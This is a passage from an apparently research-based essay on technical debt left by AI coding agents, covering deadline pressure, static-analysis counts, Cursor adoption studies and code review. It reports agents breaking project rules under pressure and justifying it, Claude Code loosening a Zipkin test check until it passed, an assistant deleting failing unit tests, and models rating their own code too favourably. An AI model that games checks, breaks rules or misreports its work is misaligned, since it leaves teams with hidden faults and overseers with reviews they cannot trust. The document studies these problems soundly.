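| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 | 0.354 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 | – |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 | 0.558 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 | 0.561 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also succeeded more often, and Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents sacrifice rules strategically to reach their goals. We would expect the same from a programmer who ships the hard-coded euro to meet her deadline. But the only other model that succeeded more often was Llama-3-70B, and its gain was small. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop in rule-following and also succeeded less often, which looks more like struggling with a harder task than trading rules for success.

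The definition of success also makes GPT-4o's gain harder to interpret. A run counted as a success if the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it refused an impossible task and gave a sound explanation. The rise from 0.609 to 0.690 could therefore reflect more justified refusals as well as more broken rules, so it doesn't show by itself how much GPT-4o gained from breaking rules.

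Jiang and Tang argue that the improvement with isolation confirms that agents break rules because they perceive pressure, not because the tasks are complex. Their results support a weaker claim, because isolation removed only part of the drop in rule-following between low and high pressure. For GPT-4o, the share of rules followed fell by 0.166 without isolation and by 0.146 with it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, isolation removed a little under half of the drop. Isolation also meant that the planner no longer had to deal with failing tools, which alone could have helped.

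Jiang and Tang also tried two simpler remedies, asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations before acting and stating the rules prominently and repeatedly. Both left it following slightly fewer rules under high pressure (0.529 and 0.511, respectively). They then had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 5, how far each agent's reasoning justified breaking a rule that the agent had acknowledged. GPT-4o scored 4.6 and Qwen3-8B 1.6, from which Jiang and Tang infer that models with stronger reasoning produce better excuses. They acknowledge that GPT-4o, which was rating its own reasoning among others, might favour reasoning like its own.

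The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved writing code. The nearest equivalent for the payment module would be a request to accept Swiss francs by five o'clock, a project rule that every change to payment code needs tests, and a test server that is down. An agent could report that it can't finish on time, or it could ship the change without tests and call it an exception. Jiang and Tang's results make the second outcome plausible, though some of the agents would presumably have broken the rule even without a deadline. Most shortcuts are taken when it is still possible to do the work properly. The programmer could have built the well-designed module in five days, and an agent could usually build it in a few more minutes.

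Austin's developer avoids reporting a delay because she fears damage to her career, whereas Jiang and Tang suspect that models treat a refusal as a failure because they were trained to be helpful. If they are right, urgency makes the user's goal seem more important than the rule without threatening the agent, and a model that gives great weight to pleasing the user then breaks the rule. A team could counter this by telling the agent, as a sensible manager would tell a programmer, that a clear report of what it couldn't finish is an acceptable result.

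### The end of the task

Programmers have deadlines in some weeks but not others, so researchers can compare the two. Every agent task has an end, so the end of the task can't explain why an agent would take more shortcuts on one day than on another. It could only help explain a constant tendency to take shortcuts, in relaxed and urgent tasks alike. Premise 3 only requires "deadline" to mean the end of the task.

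This can matter even if the agent doesn't know about it. During the task, the agent gets feedback, mostly from tests, and that feedback usually covers what works now. Ning and colleagues' results fit this account. In Java, feedback from the compiler and the tests helped the agents pass far more tests than the model did answering once. The agents got no feedback on whether their mocks responded as the real dependency would, and on that measure they did worse than standalone models in Python and only slightly better in Java. Claude Code's change to the Zipkin check passed a test run, which was the only feedback it had.

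Ning and colleagues also measured whether this might let faults through later. They introduced small faults into the programs, such as a duplicated call, a missing one, a wrong argument or two calls in the wrong order, and kept those that only the checks on mocks in the reference tests could catch. Tests written by models and agents caught, on average, between 71% (in Java) and 86% (in Python) of these faults. If a programmer later changes the payment service so that it contacts the bank twice for each sale, a test that accepts "at least once" will still pass, and the fault may go unnoticed until customers find it.

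Ignorance could explain much of this too. Error messages rarely include the value the test's author had in mind, so an agent may be unable to learn it from the feedback. An agent should have been able to work out the right number of calls in the Zipkin task from the code, but Ning and colleagues found that models often miscount calls in loops and branches. An agent that can't work out the number is like the programmer who didn't recognise her own shortcut.

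A team could try to make up for the missing consequences by describing them, as some of Deaconu and colleagues' prompts do. Besides the threats, one prompt promises to credit the model and to use its answer as the standard solution in future. Another, for the bug fixes, states that a proper patch will reduce later errors and maintenance work. None of them significantly improved the maintainability index. The promise of credit was associated with a lower index on the puzzles (p = 0.01), but the choice of prompt had no overall effect on that measure, so this difference deserves little weight. These prompts gave reasons for good work without describing it, so the results don't show whether a more specific instruction, such as keeping the currency in one place, would have worked.

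### Which deadline supports the comparison

The best support for premise 3 comes from the end of the task, when an agent, like the programmer, hands over code to checks that miss most of the extra work it will cause later. Ning and colleagues' agents improved mainly on what the checks covered. This holds whether or not anyone is in a hurry, so premise 3 is sounder without the word "deadline". We can also learn little from the studies of human time pressure about how much debt to expect from agents.

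Urgent wording in prompts only weakly supports the comparison with human deadline pressure. It can make a model's code worse or lead an agent to break a rule, but the clearest evidence comes from puzzles and travel bookings, mostly with models that are now old. Users lose nothing by leaving threats out of a prompt. A user with a deadline can state it plainly, along with what the agent may leave out and what it has to report as unfinished.

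Time limits support the analogy least. A limit the agent can't see determines which work gets delivered, and the agents that had more time finished more work without doing it more soundly. Extra time gives a human programmer less reason to take a shortcut, but it makes no difference to an agent that already has a version that passes unless its instructions or feedback tell it to continue.

The person running the agent is still subject to the deadline in every sense. She sets the five-minute limit, writes that the change has to go out today, and chooses whether to restart a run that produced nothing. If she restarts it until a run passes and then merges the result on Friday afternoon, the euro hard-coded in her payment module is partly the result of her own hurry, even if the agent would have written the same code without a deadline.

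## How much debt coding agents leave and what it costs later

Teams can tolerate agents that take shortcuts if the shortcuts are rare or hardly slow later changes. In the payment module example, the half day that the hard-coded euro adds to each change is an invented figure. To get a real one, researchers have to find the debt in AI-written code and then measure the extra work it causes. Most studies so far have only tried to find the debt.

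### Warnings in AI-written commits

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, which covers 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 public GitHub repositories. It includes only commits whose records name an AI tool, for instance by listing Copilot as a co-author in the commit message. Like a count of TODO comments, it therefore covers only what developers left visible.

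For each commit, the researchers ran the same static analysis tools on every changed source file as it stood immediately before and after the commit. They paired warnings that appeared in both versions at roughly the same place. An unpaired warning in the newer version counted as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed. An unpaired warning in the older version counted as fixed. Warnings that were already in a file therefore didn't count as introduced by the agent that edited it.

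These rules slightly favour the agents. If an agent deletes the only line that uses a variable, the tools will warn that the variable is unused, but the warning doesn't count as introduced because the agent didn't touch the line that defines the variable. A warning that disappears, however, counts as fixed wherever it was.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share | Commits that introduced any | Fixed by AI commits |
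|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code smells** | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 439,817 |
| **Correctness errors** | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Fewer than introduced |
| **Security problems** | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | About two thirds as many as introduced |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues. Those 27,677 commits introduced 484,366 issues, an average of 17.5 each, so a team that ran the same tools on every commit could find most of the issues in a small share of the commits. The average across all commits ranged from 0.89 issues for Devin to 1.95 for Claude, though the researchers point out that developers may use the agents for different kinds of work.

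The study has no human comparison group, so these figures, including the 9.1% rate, do not show whether agents leave more debt than people do. The researchers decided against one because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to collect commits that only people wrote. They also cite earlier research in which people introduced code smells during normal work and left them in place for a long time.

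### How much of this is debt

A warning points to technical debt only if the code behind it makes later changes harder. The most common smell (41,374 cases) was code that handles every error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a routine that silently ignores any failure to read a data file. Someone who later wants to know why a page's data is missing would have no error message to start from. The routine therefore counts as debt, although a developer fixed it within hours. The next most common smell was unused variables (28,272 cases), each of which might delay a reader by a few seconds.

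Most of the correctness errors (82%) were references to something undefined, such as a variable the code uses but never creates. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web content, Devin introduced such an error, which crashed the program whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. An error like this harms users straight away, but it is a bug rather than debt.

The count also misses some debt. A hard-coded euro breaks none of the 15 rules that the researchers found were broken most often. They note that their tools do not cover poor architecture, missing documentation or inadequate tests, and they excluded test files from the analysis. But they checked 99 warnings by hand and judged that about 86% pointed to a real problem, so the total of 484,366 is a reasonable count of the flaws the tools can detect.

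To find out how long the issues last, the researchers looked for each one in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. Someone may have fixed the rest, or deleted or rewritten the files for another reason.

The share of issues that survived was about the same for those less than three months old (21.3%) and those older than nine months (22.8%). Developers probably remove most issues soon or not at all, since a steady rate of removal that left only a fifth after a few weeks would leave almost none after nine months. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, a developer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. A web request that Devin wrote without a time limit in December 2024 was still in its repository when the researchers checked. The age groups may also differ in other ways, since they come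 from different periods and partly from different projects.

The overall figure may understate how long a typical issue lasts. The researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their reported accuracy scores imply that 48 of these had survived, about twice the share in the full data. A few commits that each introduced hundreds of short-lived warnings could explain the difference, because they would count heavily in the full total but much less in a sample drawn from a limited number of commits.

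### Agents compared with people

The most direct comparison would give agents and people the same tasks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, which is a research plan published before there are results. They will use problems that developers solved in open-source projects before 2021, early enough to be confident that no coding agent took part. They will restore each project to its state just before the human fix, have an agent solve the same problem, and run the same analysis tools on both results. They hypothesize that agents will leave more debt than people and accumulate it faster.

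The design may favour the agents, because the human fixes have been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. The design may also hide how debt builds up. If the agent starts each task from code that people left, as the plan describes, it never has to work around its own shortcuts.

Until that study has results, the best evidence comes from projects that adopted an AI tool at a known time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption from the first commit of a file with standing instructions for Cursor. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that had similar histories of activity but had not adopted Cursor.

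Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in the two groups. If warnings rose from 100 to 180 in projects that adopted Cursor, and from 100 to 138 in similar projects that did not, the method would attribute only the extra 42 warnings to Cursor, an increase of about 30% over the 138 expected without it. This is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. He and colleagues checked that they had done so in the months before adoption.

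| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| **Commits per month** | +2.6% (could be chance) |
| **Lines of code added per month** | +28.6% |
| **Static analysis warnings** | +30.3% |
| **Share of duplicated lines** | +7.0% (could be chance) |
| **Complexity** | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. The increases in warnings and in complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, persisted. Both increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor file also wrote most of the code, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

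More code usually means more warnings. When He and colleagues held the size of the code base and the pace of work constant, adopting Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by 9%. The tool seems to have added debt mainly by helping people write more code, and to a lesser extent by making the code more complicated. If an agent takes shortcuts at the same rate as the programmers did, but the team writes three times as much code, the team has three times as many shortcuts to find and repair.

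He and colleagues also estimated what the complexity costs. Projects whose code became more complex added fewer lines the following month. If both measures are on a logarithmic scale, as most of the paper's calculations assume, the coefficient of −0.718 for complexity means that a 41.6% rise changes the lines added by a factor of

$$1.416^{-0.718} \approx 0.78$$

That is a loss of about 22%, the closest any of these studies comes to measuring interest on AI-written code. He and colleagues report a larger loss of 64.5% when complexity doubles, but by this reading the coefficient implies 39%. Either effect is too small to explain why the gain in speed vanished, since Cursor nearly tripled the lines added in the same model. He and colleagues suspect that many developers grew frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Lines added are also a poor measure of useful work, because a developer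 who replaces ten copies of a calculation with one makes progress but adds few lines.

The Cursor versions in this study are now old, and the volunteers who run many open-source projects can drop a tool more easily than employees can. He et al. also could not see how much each project used Cursor, so their figures average the effect of adoption across heavy and light users.

### Whether the next developer is slower

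Technical debt makes later changes slower, so a simple test for it is to give the code to somebody else and time the next change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without AI.

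In the first phase, AI users finished a median of 30.7% faster. In the second phase, Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited other code. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from CodeScene, Borg's employer. If anything, code from habitual AI users led to slightly better scores.

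The experiment was likely to detect large effects but not small ones. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. If completion times had a standard deviation of half their average, a change that takes a day and a half instead of one day, as in the payment module, would be one standard deviation slower, and the experiment would very probably have detected it. Under the same assumption, a 10% slowdown would be 0.2 standard deviations, which the experiment had only about a 17% chance of detecting.

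Several features of the experiment could also have hidden a slowdown. Each new developer made only one change, so nobody worked on code that had gone through many hurried extensions. Some participants called the tasks too simple. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and if bad code made some of the others give up, their lost time is missing from the comparison. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and no participant handed the whole task to an agent. Its result is good evidence that code written by a developer with an assistant isn't much harder to extend, at least the first time, but weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote with little supervision.

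Practitioners describe more trouble than the experiment found. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reports a survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviews with 20 of them. Given a list of code problems, 68.6% of survey respondents said they had encountered overly complex implementations in AI-generated code, 46.0% hard-to-maintain code and 43.1% duplicated code. Asked for an example of AI causing problems, 33 of the 109 people who gave a usable answer described rework, such as rewriting or reverting the code. One was already doing extra work because of the same kind of debt as the hard-coded euro, in an approval system whose first version came from AI. Changing a single value there meant editing the code in six places.

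The survey also asked for examples of AI reducing debt, and 46 of the 118 people who answered described refactoring. Because each question asked for one kind of example, the answers show that AI can both add and reduce debt, but not which is more common. Everyone in the sample used AI tools, and nobody estimated how often they had seen the same problems in code that colleagues wrote by hand.

### What debt costs human teams

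Figures from human teams could give a sense of scale. Developers in Besker's doctoral thesis believed they lost an average of 23% of their time to debt. If they were right, work that would take 77 hours in clean code takes 100, about 30% longer. The payment module's interest, half a day on a one-day change, is higher than this average but not extremely so.

But the developers had no debt-free version of their software to compare with. Besker also found that architectural debt, flaws in how the main parts of a system fit together, harmed daily work the most. Static analysis tools are poor at finding it, so a code base with few warnings can still be hard to change. Developers in the survey by Ramač and colleagues named delivery delay more often than any other effect of debt. This fits Besker's figure, but it also rests on developers' perceptions.

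Studies that measure both debt and time give less consistent results. *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) compared the debt in six components of a company's software with the time developers took to resolve Jira tickets (recorded requests for a fix or a feature). The researchers measured debt with SonarQube and adjusted it for each component's size. More debt went with moderately longer times in two components, moderately shorter times in two others, and no meaningful difference in the remaining two. Debt accounted for 5% to 41% of the variation in times, depending on the component.

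If debt slowed every ticket as much as Besker's developers believe, the pattern would probably be more consistent. But the time a ticket takes mostly reflects how long it stays open. Suppose a ticket waits nine days and then takes one day of work. If debt adds half a day, the work takes 50% longer but the total time grows by only 5%, which is easy to miss among the other causes of delay. Debt also slows only the tickets that touch the affected code, but the study measured debt for whole components.

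Taking a shortcut also lets a developer finish the current ticket sooner. The ticket for the payment module closes after two days instead of five, and the component's debt rises at about the same time. With enough such tickets, high debt will appear alongside quick work, which might explain the two components where more debt went with shorter times. The study therefore doesn't show that debt is harmless, but it gives managers no reason to expect that a lower SonarQube score will speed up tickets.

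### When agents also do the later work

The maintenance studies so far mostly describe people doing the extra work that debt causes. If agents also make the later changes, the break-even point stays at six changes only if they shrink the 3 days saved and the half day of interest by the same proportion. That depends on how much of each is work that agents can do. An agent can find in seconds every place where the code assumes euros, but people may still want to check that a refund comes out right in each of those places.

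The table below compares three cases using invented figures, counting a day as eight hours. In the first, people do everything. In the other two, an agent writes code ten times faster than a person, but people still spend 4 more hours designing and checking the sound version than the quick one, and 6 hours checking a later repair. In the second case, people also spend 2 hours per change checking for problems caused by the hard-coded euro. In the third, good tests cut this to about 20 minutes.

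| | People only | Agent writes, people check | Agent writes, tests do most checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time saved by the shortcut** | 24 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| **Extra time per later change** | 4 hours | 2.2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| **Changes until the saving is gone** | 6 | 2.7 | 12 |
| **Time to remove the shortcut** | 32 hours | 8.6 hours | 8.6 hours |
| **Future changes that justify removal** | More than 8 | 4 or more | More than 17 |

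In the middle case, the shortcut is a worse decision for an agent than it was for people, because the agent removes most of the work the shortcut would have saved but only about half of the extra work it causes later. In the last case, the shortcut is a better decision than it was for people. Good tests therefore affect the result more than a faster agent does. Teams may also make more changes when each one takes less work, and so reach the break-even point sooner.

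Being able to rewrite code quickly limits the loss from a shortcut more reliably than it reduces the interest. A human team that takes the shortcut and removes it straight away ends up 8 hours behind a team that built soundly. With an agent, the difference is 2.6 hours in both of the last two columns. A shortcut is a small mistake if someone notices it and orders the repair. But if nobody does, and people keep checking each change, the team in the middle column has lost 38 hours after twenty changes.

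Agents already seem to repay some kinds of debt, since the AI-written commits on GitHub removed slightly more code smells than they introduced. Agents may be good at repairs that follow a simple pattern, such as deleting an unused variable. But the projects that adopted Cursor had an agent that could refactor, and their code still became more complex and stayed that way. The estimate that complexity slows later work pools projects with and without Cursor, so it can't show whether the tool reduced that slowdown.

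Some work, most obviously human checking, doesn't shrink when code becomes easier to write. One interviewee in Bangladesh generated about 65,000 lines in five days, then spent two weeks reviewing them and still had not looked at every file. Reviewers take longer to check code they don't understand, whoever wrote it. Rewriting adds to this work, because somebody has to confirm that the new version does what the old one did. Another respondent to the same survey described an AI-assisted refactoring that broke an existing business requirement, and a third said that an assistant had deleted a failing set of unit tests. A team that loses its tests in this way moves from the last column of the table towards the middle one.

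Outages also cost as much as before. If a change to the payment module misses one of the places that assume euros, and the shop charges Swiss customers the wrong amount for an afternoon, the refunds and lost sales are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the change. An agent may fix the code within minutes of a report, but it can't shorten the time before someone notices the fault.

The shortcut may also have affected stored data and other companies' software. If the module has stored two years of sales without a currency, someone has to work out which of them were in euros before the shop can rely on its accounts. If other companies have connected their own software to the module, each of them has to change and test its programs when the team adds a currency to every sale. An agent can rewrite the module in an hour, but those companies still have to update their software, and the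 team leaves out their time when it calculates whether the shortcut was worthwhile.

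## Code review as a corrective

Agents speed up checking less than any other part of programming, and teams do much of their checking in code review. Suppose a programmer submits the payment module with the euro hard-coded in every calculation. A colleague may spot the problem and send the module back. Review can also change what the programmer submits. If a colleague would probably notice the shortcut, her chance of getting caught (the $p$ in the inequality for deliberate shortcuts) goes up, and sound work becomes the better choice. Even if she expects no penalty, she may tidy the code and add tests because somebody will read them. These effects help a busy team because they also improve code that the colleague only skims.

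### What review does in human teams

McIntosh and colleagues used records from open-source projects to test whether code review prevents later defects. They studied Qt, VTK and ITK, after dropping Android and LibreOffice because many of those projects' reviews had no link to a bug report. For each component, meaning a directory of code, they modelled the number of defects that surfaced after a release, using size, complexity, earlier defects and measures of review, such as how many changes went in without discussion. They reported that the review measures were associated with later defects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes similar findings elsewhere. Files that later proved defective had fewer review participants and faster reviews, and defects were less likely when reviewers had more experience and knew the project better.

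The finding did not hold up well when others repeated the analysis. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, applied the same methods to McIntosh's data on Qt and to new data on Google's browser Chrome. Whether a review measure seemed to matter depended on the release and on which other measures were in the model. Models that left review out fitted the data as well or better. They discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional measures do. A further analysis suggested that the results were unstable because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

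This weakens the evidence that thorough review prevents defects, but it doesn't show that teams could do without review. Chrome requires a review of every change, so researchers can only use its data to compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones. Teams may also review their riskiest code most carefully, which would hide a benefit of thorough review.

Defects are also a poor measure of debt. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI reviewers, cites earlier studies in which most of the issues human reviewers raised concerned maintainability, and a minority concerned faults in what the program does. A reviewer who asks for the currency to be in one place saves the team half a day on each later change without preventing any defects, so a count of defects would not reflect her contribution. Reviewers also learn about the code and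 teach its author. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013) is often cited on both this transfer of knowledge and the finding of defects.

Reviewers find fewer defects when they hurry or have too much to read. Krutauz and colleagues count a review as rushed if it covers more than 200 lines an hour. According to research cited by Yang and colleagues, people review larger changes less effectively, and a smaller share of their comments is useful. Reviewers also find a defect much harder to spot when it depends on code outside the part they are inspecting. The hard-coded euro is a defect of this kind, because each calculation looks fine until the reviewer considers the others or the Swiss customers due next year.

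### What carries over to agents

The fault-finding part of code review carries over to agents most easily, because the author only has to act on a comment. An agent told to keep the currency in one place can rewrite the module, whatever led it to repeat the euro throughout it. But someone has to read and understand the code. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each. Nine, all working within their expertise, checked every change the agent made. Three who had brought unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily read the code, but watched the agent's decisions and what the program did. A payment module that handles only euros works correctly on screen, so watching it run would not reveal the problem.

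A higher chance of getting caught can affect the person who requests and submits the code, but not a deployed agent, which has nothing to lose. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. They gave more weight to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, and to the size of the change, than to the usual signs of authorship. If reviewers hold that person responsible, he or she has a reason to check the code before submitting it. However, the survey covers what reviewers say they do, and they may be less demanding when they are busy.

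The effect of anticipating a review is the most doubtful. An agent can read that a review is coming, but it may not respond as a person would. In Deaconu and colleagues' experiment, puzzle solutions were slightly worse after a prompt that announced a review, but the prompt also contained a threat. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would respond if told only that a colleague will read its work.

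Training could give agents something closer to anticipation if reviewers' decisions counted towards the score. Much would then depend on what reviewers reward. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that five agents submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Among closed pull requests, projects merged 72% of Claude's with tests and 71% of those without. The corresponding rates were 85% and 86% for OpenAI's Codex, and 44% and 61% for Devin. An agent trained to get its changes merged would therefore gain little by writing tests. Reviewers may value tests more than these rates suggest, because the pull requests with tests were also several times larger, and size alone can put a reviewer off.

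### Twice the changes for the same reviewers

Even the part of review that carries over to AI coding agents takes people's time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to review when a mid-sized software company wrote far more code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month, and named AI as the way to do it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

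| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests per active developer per month** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| **Median size** | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| **Reviewed by a person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed by a person who left a comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Reviewed by an AI tool** | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to the AI tools (their main estimate is a factor of 1.46), but reviewers have to handle all of it.

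Suppose a reviewer has five hours a month and used to check 20 changes, which gave her 15 minutes for each. If she now gets 2.09 times as many changes in the same five hours, she has about 7 minutes for each. The changes are also longer. At the median sizes, she would have to read about 510 lines an hour, up from 140 and well past the 200 at which Krutauz and colleagues call a review rushed.

The company's reviewers seem to have avoided this by skipping changes. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many for each reviewer. But the share with a human comment fell so far that each reviewer commented on only about 1.1 times as many as before:

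$$\frac{3.1 \times (21/39)}{1.5} \approx 1.1$$

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the number of pull requests tripled, but the number with a human comment grew about 1.7 times, because there were more reviewers.

Other data also show strain on code review. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites GitHub figures for 2025, when pull requests rose by 23% and review comments by 0.35%, so there were 18% fewer comments per pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

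People may take longer to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The paper's own study, at its authors' company, found no extra rounds, but AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

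### What flat revert rates leave out

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company. The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change decreased slightly. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is weak evidence, because more lenient reviewers also merge more. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, when someone has found a reason to undo the change.

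Teams usually revert a change because it broke something, so reverts are a reasonable signal of serious faults but a poor signal of debt. Nobody would revert the payment module for hard-coding the euro, because customers in the euro area can pay. When the shop opens in Switzerland, perhaps a year and twenty changes later, reverting the original pull request would remove the whole payment system. The team will instead write new pull requests to add the Swiss franc wherever the euro is hard-coded, and these will count towards the company's target.

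He and colleagues also checked whether AI-labelled pull requests were followed by more bug fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after another pull request. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance (p = 0.78). The check covers only the same author and at most 14 days, whereas technical debt often slows down other people months later. Over the whole period, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

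The flat rates are therefore good evidence against a sudden rise in changes that fail soon after release, which is all He and colleagues claim. To find technical debt, they would have had to compare how long similar changes to the same files took at the start and at the end.

### How much AI reviewers catch

The company filled much of the gap with AI review, and some teams have gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose product contains no code written by hand. The agent that writes a change has other agents review it, then revises it until they approve it. Human review is optional. The repository reached about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. Reading that much code at 200 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly 12 hours a day.

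Lopopolo argues for letting changes through because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is plausible for faults that somebody notices, but nobody corrects the hard-coded euro until it causes a problem, and by then the shop may have stored two years of sales without a currency. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of such a code base will hold up over the years.

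Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find. From 98 open-source projects, they collected 1,000 code changes that had each introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The agents received the change, its description and a copy of the project, with no indication that the change contained a bug. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. An older model, Opus 4.6, did so 47.7% of the time, so the score rose by half in about five months.

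The AI review agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people found plus 64.2% of the rest. That figure combines separate results, and people who work with an AI reviewer may gain less. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

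These scores are also a poor measure of how well agents catch debt, because Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style, naming, tests and refactoring, which often deal with it. Among the problems that remained, people's odds of catching maintainability problems, relative to ordinary functional faults, were 2.7 times as high as the agents'. Agents also did worse when they needed to know more than the change itself showed. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private code bases at one company, where they needed such context more often.

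A count of known bugs can't measure false alarms. Zhang and colleagues instead collected pull requests that AI tools had reviewed on GitHub and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. The tool with the highest precision had 75.5% of its suggestions taken up, and the one with the highest recall had raised 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to fix. A combined score of precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of up to 50 lines, mostly because the tools missed more issues. Experts who read 150 of the comments judged that 60.7% identified a real issue. Most of the researchers work for the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. However, the tools' order on precision was similar on a separate set of changes with issues that experts had labelled.

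False alarms use up the time that AI review was supposed to save. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per change, so a reviewer with 40 changes a month would have about 240 findings to check. If 39% of them were wrong, the rate in the experts' sample of other tools' comments, and each took three minutes to dismiss, she would spend 4.7 of her five hours on false alarms.

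She could leave the findings to the agent that wrote the code, but it may then try to fix code that was already correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code too much, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. An agent that has to revise until every reviewer is satisfied might add unnecessary checks and special cases, which the next person to change the module will have to read.

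Whether AI review makes up for lost human review depends on how many shortcuts it catches. If the two kinds of reviewer miss shortcuts independently, the number that a team merges is

$$N s\,(1 - h\,d_h)(1 - a\,d_a)$$

where $N$ is the number of changes and $s$ is the share that contain a shortcut. $h$ and $a$ are the shares of changes that get a human comment and an AI review, and $d_h$ and $d_a$ are the chances that each of these catches the shortcut. Suppose that people who comment catch half of all shortcuts, silent approvals catch none, and $s$ stays the same. With the company's figures, AI review would have to catch only 15% of shortcuts to keep the share of merged changes that contain one where it was. To keep their total number where it was, with 3.1 times as many changes, it would have to catch 90%.

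A team could reasonably accept more shortcuts in total if it gets more features. But somebody has to remove those shortcuts or work around them, and the number of reviewers at the company grew by only half.

### When author and reviewer miss the same things

The formula assumes that reviewers miss defects independently of one another. This is least likely to hold when the same model writes and reviews the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they often rate code and other work more favourably when they have just produced it. The bias was much weaker or absent when the work came from other models or from people. So an agent should not review a change in the same conversation in which it wrote it.

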